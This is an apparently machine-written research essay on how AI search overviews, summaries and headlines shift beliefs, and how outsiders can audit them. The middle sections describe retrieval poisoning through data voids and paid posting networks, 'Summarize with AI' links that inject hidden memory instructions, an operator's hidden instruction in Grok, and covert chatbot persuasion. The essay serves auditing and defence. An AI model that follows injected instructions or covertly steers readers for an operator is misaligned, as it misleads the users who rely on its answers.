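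Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, and the true shift could be zero. The open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

Part of the explanation is that the covert arguments seldom came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But people who did see the arguments also moved little, by an estimated 0.068. Those whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive exchanges as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The passages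 about basic income had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Some of this carries over to summaries. People in experiments read the text they are given, so the effect on them is larger than the effect on everyone who might come across the same text in daily life. A brief mention among other things also seems to affect readers much less than a sustained argument does, and an overview that someone glances at while looking for a phone number is closer to a brief mention.

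The 1-point figure doesn't carry over to search summaries, though, because the chatbot had to wait for a chance to raise its point, while a summary directly answers the question a person typed. Someone who searches for the risks of raw milk gets an overview of those risks. People who search are also more likely to be undecided than people whose existing view a chatbot is instructed to oppose, and the experiments on unfamiliar topics suggest that undecided people change their views more.

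The 21 points don't apply to summaries either. They come from an argument several times longer than most summaries people read, aimed at one person's stated position, in which objections could be answered. Effects on policy opinions are a fairer comparison. One-sided search summaries moved support for health policies by 0.04 and 0.23, both below the 0.36 of the open conversation. For someone who reads a summary on an unfamiliar subject, an immediate shift of 0.1 to 0.15 from a mild slant and about 0.25 from a one-sided text seems a reasonable guess. Both estimates are based on only a handful of topics.

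### Simulated readers

Testing thousands of summaries on thousands of people would be expensive, so researchers may be tempted to use language models in place of readers. For example, they could describe a 54-year-old nurse from Leeds to a model, show it a summary and ask what the nurse would now believe.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested whether models can predict how individual people's views change. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each subject. They then asked six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, to predict each person's second answer from the person's first answer, the comments they had read, their familiarity with the subject,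 their demographic details and the results of a short personality survey.

On average, five of the six models were not clearly biased towards either side, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. A typical prediction was off by 0.64 to 0.90 of a point on a five-point scale, depending on the model, which is several times larger than the effects of summaries that researchers are trying to measure. The models chose neutral answers too often. They also changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no relation to the human rankings.

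Without people's real first answers, none of the six models could predict what people believed from their age, job, education and personality. The models' predictions of the second answers were then wrong too. Removing the demographic and personality details made little consistent difference.

Researchers who test the wording of summaries on simulated readers may find strong framing effects that real people don't show. Half of the participants rated a statement in favour of each idea and half rated the opposite statement. People's ratings of basic income fell by similar amounts under both wordings, 0.43 and 0.36 of a point. Ratings from the readers simulated by Gemini 3 Flash fell by 0.54 under one wording and 0.05 under the other, and ratings from those simulated by Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 0.50 and 0.13.

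Newer models may do better, although among these six the more capable ones weren't reliably more accurate. Pohl and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models reproduced the main findings of psychology experiments, but with larger effects than in people. Models might be good enough to roughly rank which summaries to test first, or to spot a question that readers could misunderstand, but they aren't accurate enough to estimate a shift of a tenth of a point.

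The saving is also smaller than it sounds. Xu, Dash and colleagues paid 2,004 real people a dollar each, or about $2,000 in total.

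## Finding deliberate steering of summaries and headlines

In the search experiment on raw milk and three other health topics, GPT-4o left out one side because the researchers had told it to. A dairy or a campaign group might want Google's real overviews to leave out one side too.

Most distortion is not deliberate. Nobody obviously gains when Apple's model mentions ethnicity more often for Asian people than for white people, and Google had no reason to want a drone headline that contradicted PCMag's article. But the wording of a summary rarely shows whether anyone intended its slant, so an auditor also needs to ask who gains from the slant and look for evidence of how it got there, such as a payment, a hidden instruction or a batch of near-identical articles.

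### Who could steer a top line

The company that operates a product can steer its summaries and headlines most directly, because it writes the standing instructions that the model follows in every answer. It could favour its advertisers, its own services or a political side. Outsiders can't change those instructions, but a propagandist, fraudster or marketing agency can publish claims where the model is likely to find them. A business can also edit its own pages so that models quote them more often. Much of this editing is harmless, as when a museum puts its opening hours in plain text.

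Top lines are an attractive target because they hide where a claim came from. In a list of ten search results, a misleading page appears beside nine others with its web address visible. An AI overview blends that page with others into one answer, and few readers open the pages it cites. A planted page can therefore mislead people even if nobody visits it, as long as a model retrieves it.

### Instructions from the operator

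In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction telling it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. Users could find it because Grok displayed its reasoning. Google's overviews don't show theirs, so a similar instruction there would be much harder to catch.

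Operators also have a commercial motive for steering. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers browsed real Kindle titles and chose one to receive. When a search page put sponsored books near the top without disclosing it, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to take a sponsored book, 61.2% did. A chatbot that only included sponsored books among its suggestions, without promoting them, had far less influence. Labelling the books as sponsored made little difference.

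Few participants noticed the promotion. On average, 17.9% of the books they identified as promoted were actually sponsored, counting people who suspected nothing as zero. The figure fell to 9.5% when the chatbot hid its intent. An overview would probably influence people less than a conversation.

### Planted claims

BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain got ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews to repeat a false claim about his success at eating hot dogs, according to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. There was presumably little else online to contradict the claim. Researchers call a subject with little or no reliable coverage a data void.

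Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, set up 56 data voids, published a page for each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted pages appeared in 31% of answers, which nearly always used their content and linked to them. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference. Every question used the unusual terms or framing of the planted page, as though someone had already urged the person to look it up. A parent who asks about an invented supplement by name might therefore get the planted page, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a parent asks which supplements are safe for children.

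Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, used ordinary accounts on public websites to post about a concept they had made up. Eight of ten AI search services cited the posts within seven days. The team then paid an agency $14 to publicise an invented research topic. The agency put out 13 posts in 28 minutes, and within an hour one service cited one of them and repeated phrases the team had planted as markers. This was a single purchase, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that anyone can reliably change an answer of their choosing. A false claim about vaccines, for example, would have to displace thousands of other pages, because it isn't a new topic with no competition.

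Political actors may benefit from the same gaps. Guerra and colleagues cite research by Alyukov and others, who attribute the appearance of Kremlin-linked websites in chatbot answers to data voids rather than a flood of disinformation. Political actors could also plant material in user-generated content. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a finding that around 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions go to such content.

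The largest operation that researchers have mapped mostly advertises ordinary products such as skin cream, liver tablets and financial services. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese marketing agency, then used the accounts that posted them to find others that promoted the same clients in a coordinated way. They found 1,985 accounts on three platforms and 466,357 articles that looked like paid promotion, though only the two they ordered are certain to have been paid for. On one platform, Bilibili, the median account had nine followers, so human readers can hardly have been the main audience.

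### Pages written to be quoted

Generative engine optimization, or GEO, is marketers' term for making pages more visible in AI answers. An early academic study, cited by Guerra and colleagues, found that one kind of edit could more than double the presence of a lower-ranked page in an answer. *E-GEO* (2025) matched 13,746 shopping queries with Amazon listings and tested ways of rewriting product descriptions on five AI systems. A program that improved its own rewriting instructions beat all 15 hand-written approaches and settled on much the same strategy for different products and systems. If one strategy works everywhere, sellers will probably all adopt it, and its advantage may shrink.

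Some businesses also try to instruct the reader's own assistant. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens an assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found buttons that added hidden instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. An assistant that keeps memories between conversations could then favour the company weeks later, when the reader has forgotten the button.

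Microsoft's researchers examined 60 days of links in email traffic and found 50 such requests from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including health and finance sites and one security vendor. Microsoft, which sells security software, did not report how many people clicked the links or how often an assistant followed the requests. It says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

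### From an attempt to a reader

An attempt to steer an AI answer matters to readers only if it changes the answer and the answer then changes what they think or do. Microsoft documented such attempts. Germain, Guerra's team and Liu's team showed that planted text can get into answers, but didn't measure its effect on readers.

Evidence about readers comes from experiments in which the researchers controlled the text, such as the e-book study and Xu and colleagues' test of one-sided health summaries. None of these studies followed a planted claim from a web page, through a real overview, to the opinion of someone who had searched for the subject. Combined with the evidence that claims can be planted, they make harm plausible, but the data-void experiments used the subjects on which planting is easiest, and few people may look those up.

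### Asking the same question about two names

The simplest audit is to ask two questions that differ only in the party, person or product named. Lubin, a reporter for The Independent, searched Google in 2025 for "is trump in cognitive decline" and got a message that no AI Overview was available. The same query about Joe Biden produced a summary. The Verge had noticed the discrepancy first.

The difference could also be because Trump was in office and Biden wasn't. A study reported by ADM+S found that Google withheld overviews most often for political figures and sensitive political topics, and suggested that Google may deliberately be more cautious with ongoing news. An auditor could separate this caution from favouritism by adding former Republican presidents and current leaders of other countries to the test. If Google also withheld overviews about the foreign leaders, the gap between Trump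 and Biden would be weak evidence of favouritism.

Tang and colleagues ran paired audits of products for 14 clients of the network. They asked each of eight assistants three times for recommendations in the client's category, and checked whether the answers named the client or a leading rival outside the network. The answers named the client 52% of the time and the rival 68%. Because the 334 answers came from only 14 questions, the client's rate could be anywhere from 37 points below the rival's to 7 points above it. The comparison also can't show what the campaign achieved, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these clients without it.

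Political pairs are harder to match. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs a topic associated with the left with one associated with the right, and has a model score the difference in treatment from 0 (none) to 2 (frequent or obvious). If one topic has better evidence behind it, a fair answer will look biased on this scale, and the judging model may itself be biased. Auditors can also ask neutral questions that name no party and count which parties come up, as *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) did before EU and US elections. With this method, heavy news coverage of a governing party can look like favouritism.

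An auditor with a fresh account may also miss a slant that depends on the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed in small talk before asking about subjects such as abortion, climate change and pineapple on pizza. The answers depended on the user's political identity, and Grok adjusted its answers even on gun control, on which the user had revealed no view.

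### Asking again, and on other days

The same question can get different answers minutes apart. In Tang's audit, three runs of a question on one assistant agreed about whether to name the client only 71% of the time. If a planted claim appears in a share p of answers, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a claim appears in 30% of answers, three runs will miss it about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34), and ten runs will miss it about 3% of the time.

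Runs should also be spread over days or weeks. In Liu's experiments, services took from 24 hours to more than five days to cite the new posts, so a check the next morning would have missed most of that period. Auditors also need answers from before the suspected planting to tell whether anything changed. Even then, a change may come from a new version of the product. *Auditing Political Alignment* found that assistants' handling of political questions changed between versions. Google bans automated queries made without its permission, which makes large audits risky for anyone who depends on its services.

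### Looking at who wrote the cited pages

An auditor can compare the pages an AI overview cites with the ordinary results for the same search. A page that appears only in the overview deserves a closer look, but it is weak evidence of steering because Google's overviews often cite such pages anyway. The comparison also misses a planted page that appears prominently in both.

Tracing the author gives better evidence. Tang's team checked 1,580 pages that nine assistants had cited in answers to shopping questions, using three rules, each looser than the last. The table shows the share of pages each rule linked to the network, for all the assistants and for Wenxin, which is run by the Chinese search company Baidu.

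| Rule for linking a page to the network | All nine assistants | Wenxin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A known network account wrote it | 4.5% | 18% |
| Or it matches a network article's title or byline | 7.2% | 22% |
| Or it names the client at all | 20% | 38% |

The strictest rule misses copies on other websites, and the loosest counts honest reviews of the client's products. Wenxin's figures are probably high because it took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, a self-publishing platform that Baidu owns.

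Checking a summary against its sources would miss this kind of steering. When asked to rank makers of road bikes, Wenxin described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" in two runs out of three, and the king was one of the network's clients. Wenxin had repeated its sources accurately, but 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles naming that brand. Google's AI Overviews named a rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

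Coordination is harder to disguise than wording. For the median small client on Bilibili, in 61.5% of the weeks when an account promoted the client, another account did too, compared with 29.4% if their timing had been random. But checking for shared timing finds only organised networks, because a single planted page or an instruction from the operator leaves no such pattern.

### Taking the suspect page away

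The most direct test is to generate the answer with and without the suspect page. Outsiders can't delete a page from Google's index, but they can collect the pages an AI overview cited and have a model write many answers from them, half without the suspect page. If a brand appears in 12 of 20 answers with the page and 3 of 20 without it, the page probably affects whether the brand is mentioned.

Removing one page may change nothing if other pages contain the same text. One article behind the bicycle hierarchy shared a 2,630-character passage with another cited page, so an auditor would have to remove both. The auditor's model may also behave differently from Google's, or may have learned the claim in training.

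Tang and colleagues found that answers named a client 59% of the time when at least one cited page named it and 15% of the time otherwise. This doesn't show what would happen if those pages were removed, because a well-known brand is likely to appear in both the pages and the answer. The experiments with invented concepts provide stronger evidence because they add a page where there was nothing before, so any planted text in an answer probably came from that page.

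### What companies do about it

On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that its existing spam rules also cover AI answers in Search, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Sites that try to manipulate these answers may rank lower or disappear from the results. On the same day, Google (2026) announced a guide to help website owners appear in AI answers. Google therefore encourages owners to tune their pages for AI answers but bans manipulation, and it is often hard to tell from a page alone which of the two its owner has done.

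Outside evidence of enforcement concerns "best of" lists in which a company ranks itself first. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, the search consultant Lily Ray examined Google's answers to 100 queries about business products on three dates between April and June 2026. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 83% of the answers that cited such a list did not recommend the company behind it, while Ray's article for Search Engine Journal puts the share at 69%. Ray concludes that Google has changed how it treats these lists, though she advises companies on such changes for a living.

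Data from the marketing company Scrunch seem to point the other way. *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that AI answers mentioned a brand 39% of the time when they cited the brand's own list and 19% of the time otherwise, though recommendations rose only from 4% to 7%. Both findings can be true, because a brand recommended 7% of the time is still left out 93% of the time. To tell whether Ray's 83% shows that Google penalises these companies, we would need to know how often it would recommend them without the lists. Scrunch's comparison has a baseline, but brands with their own lists may also be better known.

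Microsoft says that its Copilot assistant filters out known kinds of hidden requests, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete what it remembers. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. That is encouraging, but Microsoft gives no success rate.

Readers can't rely on AI answers to warn them about planted content. In Guerra's experiment, only 26.8% of the planted content that models cited or used came with a warning. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes having a model judge how reliable each source is and drop high-risk pages before it writes the answer. Such a filter would need to assess pages together to catch a network whose articles each look normal.

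In March 2026, a national consumer-rights broadcast in China exposed a marketing service that got AI assistants to recommend a fictitious product. The internet regulator then began a campaign that covered this kind of marketing. Tang's team found that ranked lists fell from 50% of the network's articles on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, but the number of accounts publishing promotions each month did not fall after the broadcast. The bicycle brand's campaign changed abruptly in September, when most of its new articles were no longer rankings and many warned readers about misleading rankings or AI answers before presenting the brand's "real" standing.

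## Estimating the total effect on a population

A page about an invented supplement, planted in a data void, may fool most of the people who find it but do little harm overall, because few people search for the supplement. A newspaper headline that shifts each reader's beliefs only slightly may do far more harm if tens of millions of people see it. Comparing their total effects requires knowing both how much each one shifts its readers' beliefs and how many people read it.

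In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand made this comparison for headlines about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook.

### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

According to VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation*, the team first measured how persuasive the headlines were by asking 8,603 Americans how willing they were to get vaccinated, showing them either a neutral post or one of 40 posts that fact-checkers had debunked, and then asking again. A single debunked post lowered their intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average. The team then repeated this with 10,122 people and 90 vaccine articles that Facebook users had shared widely.

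Other people rated the headlines on several qualities, including how surprising or plausible they were and which party they favoured. The only rating that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harmed people's health. Once the researchers allowed for that, whether the headline was false made no clear difference.

This let the researchers estimate the effect of headlines they hadn't tested. They used human ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links about the vaccine from the first three months of 2021. They then combined each prediction with Facebook's count of how many users had seen the link. The links had 2.7 billion views, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation accounted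 for 0.3% of the views.

CIDRAP's *Study* averages the results across Facebook's 233 million American users. Misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 points per user. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered it by 2.28 points, 46 times as much.

The smaller figure can be roughly checked. Flagged links had 8.7 million views, about one for every 27 users. If each view lowered intentions by 1.5 points, the average drop across all users would be 1.5 / 27, or about 0.06 points.

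The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", followed by a note that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating. It had 54.9 million views, over six times as many as all the flagged links together. It would have done as much damage as all of them if it lowered each viewer's intention to get vaccinated by only about a quarter of a point. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but Walsh writes in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news* that more than 90% of people browsing social media read nothing beyond the headline.

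### What the 46-fold figure depends on

The team's best-known estimate is that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated if nobody had seen this content. Allen called it a "back-of-the-envelope estimate", according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). A drop of 2.28 percentage points in intention to get vaccinated among 233 million users is about 5.3 million people, so the estimate implies that a little over half of them would have acted on their intention. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* uses a similar rate of 0.6, but notes that studies in other settings found rates between 0.33 and 0.55. Applying those rates to the 5.3 million people gives 1.8 to 2.9 million more vaccinated Americans.

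A larger uncertainty is whether a headline works as well on a busy feed as in a survey, and researchers have to guess at much of the answer. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect would remain a day after people had watched it as a YouTube advertisement they couldn't skip. The video had moved opinion on immigration by 16 points in a survey experiment. If half of that remained, the effect would be 8 points, and if a tenth remained, it would be 1.6.

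Both discounts apply to flagged and unflagged links, so they could greatly reduce the 3 million while leaving the ratio of 46 roughly unchanged.

Repetition could change the ratio. The 2.7 billion views average about 12 per user, and multiplying effects by views assumes the twelfth headline is as persuasive as the first. If each further headline adds less, the multiplication overstates the effect of the unflagged stories, which people saw often, more than that of the flagged ones. To make the two effects equal, it would have to overstate the unflagged stories' effect by a factor of 46 relative to the flagged stories' effect.

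*Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* reports three experiments in which a single exposure to misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines did not measurably lower people's intention to get vaccinated. The researchers suggest that most people may already have made up their minds. The effect may also have been too small to detect. If the standard deviation of people's answers is 40 points, a shift of 1.5 points is a d of about 0.04, and detecting it takes about 10,000 people per group by the usual rule of thumb. Allen's team needed fewer people because it asked everyone the same questions beforehand. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes from a mixed set of experiments that the average effect on intentions is small, which is consistent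 with a shift of 1.5 points.

The 2.28 points also aren't all due to bad headlines. The experiments compared each headline with a neutral post, so the estimate includes any effect a carefully worded report of the same event would have had. Some of the deaths were real, and Your Local Epidemiologist's *How should we address stories of death after vaccination?* points out that one vaccine did cause rare fatal clotting. A reader who becomes slightly more hesitant on learning this has not necessarily been misled. In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*, Allen and Rand prefer to define misinformation broadly, as anything that leaves people misinformed. To apply that definition to a headline, researchers need to know what people would have believed after reading a fair one.

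### A formula for one top line

The same reasoning works for any top line, with one addition. Some readers go on to the body, which may correct the first impression. Suppose a line has N readers, and s is the share of them who stop there. T is the belief shift from the top line alone, and F is the shift that remains in people who read everything. Then

total influence = N × [s × T + (1 − s) × F].

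To find the harm from bad wording, subtract the same total for a faithful line about the same facts. With T₀ and F₀ as the shifts that the faithful line would cause,

harm = N × [s × (T − T₀) + (1 − s) × (F − F₀)].

The experiments by Carcioppolo and colleagues measured these differences directly, because they compared misleading headlines with accurate ones. A misleading headline lowered scores by roughly 0.6 of a standard deviation among people who saw nothing else and by roughly 0.2 among people who also read the article. If 90% of readers stop at the headline, the average harm is

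0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56

per reader. If half stop, it is 0.4, and if nobody does, it is 0.2.

N can range from a handful of readers to tens of millions, while s cannot exceed 1 and T is seldom large for a few words of text. This is why the Tribune's headline could have a larger total effect than thousands of flagged links. Similarly, a rare but shocking error, such as the false alert about Luigi Mangione, may have a smaller total effect than a slight slant in a summary that half the country reads.

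### A thousand overviews

Xu and colleagues counted errors in Google's AI Overviews. In the 7,491 overviews they could check, the cited pages contradicted 2,609 claims, or about 350 per 1,000 overviews. Including claims on which the cited pages disagreed with one another raises the figure to about 530, though at least one cited page supported each of those claims.

Readers click on about 10 cited sources per 1,000 overviews, compared with these 350 contradicted claims, based on the 1% of visits in which Pew Research Center recorded such a click. An overview typically cites eight pages. If only one of them contradicts a given claim and readers are equally likely to click on each, fewer than one reader in 1,000 would open a page that contradicts something in the overview. The browser experiment by Agarwal and Sen implies closer to 30 clicks, which would raise the estimate to about one reader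 in 1,000.

To estimate harm from the number of errors, suppose that 1,000 people each read one overview and that the 350 contradicted claims are all in different overviews, so that 350 people read a contradicted claim. This is the maximum, and the real number is probably lower because errors probably cluster. Between 73% and 91% of searches with an overview end without a visit to a website, which gives a range for s. No experiment has measured F for overviews, so the calculation uses a third of T, based on the headline experiments.

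T has to be a guess too. The one-sided health summaries that Xu, Dash and colleagues tested moved attitudes by about 0.25 of a standard deviation, and a mild slant probably moves them by 0.1 to 0.15. On a 0-to-100 scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, those are shifts of 5 points and about 2.5 points. Many errors would move attitudes much less, so the table also includes a shift of half a point. The table gives the average harm in points across all 1,000 readers, assuming that a faithful overview would have moved nobody.

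| Shift from the overview alone (T) | Half stop there | 73% stop there | 91% stop there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 points | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 2.5 points | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 5 points | 1.16 | 1.43 | 1.64 |

The harm rises by about 40% from the left of the table to the right, and tenfold from top to bottom. Even if reading the sources removed the whole effect (F = 0), the difference between 73% and 91% would change the result by only a quarter. More precise click counts would therefore improve the estimate only slightly, much less than a good experiment on how one wrong claim in an ordinary overview affects a reader.

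The estimate in the bottom row is probably far too high. Every claim in the one-sided summaries pushed readers in the same direction, but an overview with a claim that its sources contradict usually has a dozen others that they support.

The table also leaves out slant that a fidelity check can't detect. Suppose every overview on some subject leaned mildly one way without making a false claim, so that T was 2.5 points for all 1,000 readers instead of 350. With 73% stopping at the overview, the average shift would be about 2 points, more than the worst case in the table. GPT-4o's accurate summaries of the Seattle General Strike suggest that such a lean is possible, although they moved opinion less than a one-sided text did.

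N is less certain than it looks, because some people scroll past an overview without reading it. In the search experiment, about a fifth of participants misremembered whether their page had contained an AI summary. If only half of the people shown an overview read it, every figure in the table halves.

### Scaling up to a country

Google says more than 2.5 billion people see AI Overviews each month. If each person saw one overview a month, and the audit's error rate held for ordinary searches, they would together see about 870 million contradicted claims a month. The error rate for ordinary searches can't be inferred from the audit, because it used trending searches in the United States and more than a third of the overviews were about sport.

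A large number of errors also need not change public opinion. The vaccine-sceptical stories in the Facebook study all made the vaccine seem more dangerous, so their effects added up. An overview that puts Artemis II into lunar orbit and one that gives a film the wrong year leave two people with unrelated mistakes. Reducing 870 million such errors may be worthwhile, but together they don't amount to a shift in what a country thinks about anything. Errors would have to lean the same way on the same subject to do that, as they might if a company steered its model's answers or if a model had a consistent slant.

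A separate calculation for each subject avoids the problem. Estimating the effect for raw milk, for example, would require knowing how many people search for it in a month, how often an overview appears, and what share of those overviews omit the risk of dangerous bacteria. Google has the first two numbers but doesn't publish them in a form that would allow this calculation.

### What the estimate can't include yet

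The formula covers only one reading. People who search regularly may see the same slant dozens of times, and researchers don't know whether the effect builds up or levels off. In the eight-week chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose conversations gave the chatbot more chances to argue its case were no more persuaded than others.

Fading lowers the estimate. In the same experiment, people whose conversations had offered an opening shortly before the final survey moved by 0.099 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.059 for people who had an opening at any time in the last week and 0.034 for the whole group. We would expect this pattern if each argument wore off within days. But even the highest figure was under a third of the effect of a single open conversation, so fading can't be the only reason the covert persuasion was weak.

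Some effects seem to last much longer. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* describes 48 comparisons of people who had or hadn't seen advertisements on subjects such as climate change and election fraud. For climate change, the researchers still found differences 229 days after people saw the advertisements. These were quasi-experiments, in which people aren't assigned to groups purely at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Watching a video designed to change your mind is also a stronger intervention than glancing at an overview.

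People also have other sources. A parent who reads a lopsided overview about raw milk may already know someone who fell ill, or may mention the overview to a doctor the next day. Participants in the search experiment answered the questions before they could have a conversation like that. Other sources could also reinforce the error, especially if they took it from the same overview.

Finally, many of the 350 contradicted claims are too trivial to affect any belief that matters. The audit counts a wrong orbit and a wrong dosage equally, and Xu and colleagues say they did not measure whether readers believed the errors. If one contradicted claim in ten is serious enough to change what a reader thinks or does, 1,000 overviews contain about 35 of them, and all the figures in the table fall to a tenth of their size. In a few days, a small team could sort the 2,609 contradicted claims by how much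 each would matter to the person who searched.

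## Choosing remedies and testing them

A team that sorted the contradicted claims in Google's overviews by importance would know which errors to fix first, but not how to fix them. Publishers and platforms can choose from about eight remedies, from leaving the publisher's headline alone to telling readers afterwards that a summary was wrong.

### Changing or blocking the line

The simplest remedy is to keep the publisher's headline. That would have prevented the reversed drone headline, and readers who spot a mistake would blame the right people. It doesn't guarantee a better headline, since the journalists in the Springfield test left the false claim uncorrected at least as often as the models did. Readers also may not find human headlines more believable. In an experiment in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), people who saw no labels rated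 ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate, on a six-point scale, than human headlines for the same stories. Half of the stories were false, so this shows only that the model's wording was more believable. The main difficulty is that sometimes there is no human headline to keep, as with a search overview or a Discover topic that covers several sites.

A platform could instead compare each AI-written line with its article and block those that don't match, though an automated checker will also block some good lines. If 10 headlines in 100 were wrong, a checker with HallOumi's error rates in the health audit would block 9 of the 10, along with about 22 of the 90 correct ones. Losing those correct headlines is reasonable if the publisher's own headline replaces each blocked one.

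Blocking a whole overview whenever one statement fails would remove far more accurate text. Suppose an overview has seven statements, all supported. If HallOumi passes each one with a probability of 0.761 and its errors are independent, all seven pass with a probability of 0.761⁷, or about 15%, so the platform would discard about 85% of its faultless overviews of this length. Deleting only the sentences that fail would be better, though that can change the emphasis of the rest.

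If a headline fails because it dropped a condition, an editor can put the condition back. Carcioppolo's larger study suggests that this helps readers, since the accurate headlines that did better in that study included such details. Restoring the condition adds a few words, so a platform would have to give up four-word headlines. It is also hard to automate, because special prompts and decoding settings have not reliably kept a summary's scope and tone close to its source's.

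Highlighting the parts of an answer that the model has low confidence in is a poor substitute for stating the condition. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults text from real AI Overviews on nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Some people saw low-confidence passages highlighted in orange, and others also saw high-confidence passages in green. Both versions lowered trust in the answer, and orange alone lowered it more. They conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether the model's confidence is high or low, but they never tested green alone, so the orange may have caused the whole drop. They also measured trust in the answer as a whole, which doesn't show whether readers doubted the right sentences.

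### Moving the summary and showing its sources

Moving a summary from the top of the page to the middle is easy and, judging by the mock search pages on health topics, reduces its influence. But it weakens good summaries as much as bad ones, so it improves beliefs only if whatever takes the top position is more reliable. That may not be the case when the first search result is poor.

Making sources more visible appears to be a safer choice. In June 2026 Google said it had added more links within its AI answers, along with previews of the linked sites (Hutchinson, 2026, *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews*). Readers may use such links to check the answer, or they may simply trust it more because the links are there.

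Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers were cut to three sentences and came with no links, one link or five. Some people got relevant links, while others got links from other participants' questions. Answers with links earned more trust than answers without them, even when the links came from someone else's question, although relevant links earned more. Five links earned no more trust than one.

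People checked a link on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had links (just under 10%), and "checking" meant only holding the mouse over the link to see its address. People who checked trusted the answer less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or doubtful people may have been more likely to check, and the experiment can't show which.

Links also raised trust in the overviews in Li and Aral's study, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. People who had links clicked more and spent longer on the answer. The gain in trust was clear on only three of the nine questions, including one about inflation policy, and not on those about vaccines, healthcare or climate change. Ding's leftover links may have done worse than valid ones because they came from other people's questions and looked out of place, while an invented link can look right.

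Visible links therefore help the minority of readers who check them, but they can mislead everyone else if the linked pages don't support the answer, as often happened in the health audit. A platform should fix these mismatches before it makes the links more prominent.

### Labels and warnings

Altay and Gilardi also tested labels. In their first experiment, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half were true, and ChatGPT had written half of the true headlines and half of the false ones. Some people saw the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on every AI-written headline, and others saw it on a mixture of AI-written and human headlines. Another group saw a label that marked false headlines as false.

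The AI label lowered people's accuracy ratings and their willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for the "false" label. It did so for both true and false headlines, including human-written ones that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled. In two earlier experiments with 4,034 Americans, reported in a 2022 paper co-authored by Pennycook, people were also more likely to reject true headlines when they thought AI had written them.

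The second experiment tested why by varying the definition of "AI-generated". Some people read that AI had improved the clarity and style of the text, others that AI had written a first draft, and others that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered ratings only for people given the last definition or no definition, which suggests that people assume the most extreme meaning. A bare label on a Discover headline could therefore lead readers to distrust an article that a journalist wrote. "Headline written by AI, article by PCMag staff" would be clearer, but it takes up as much space as the headline.

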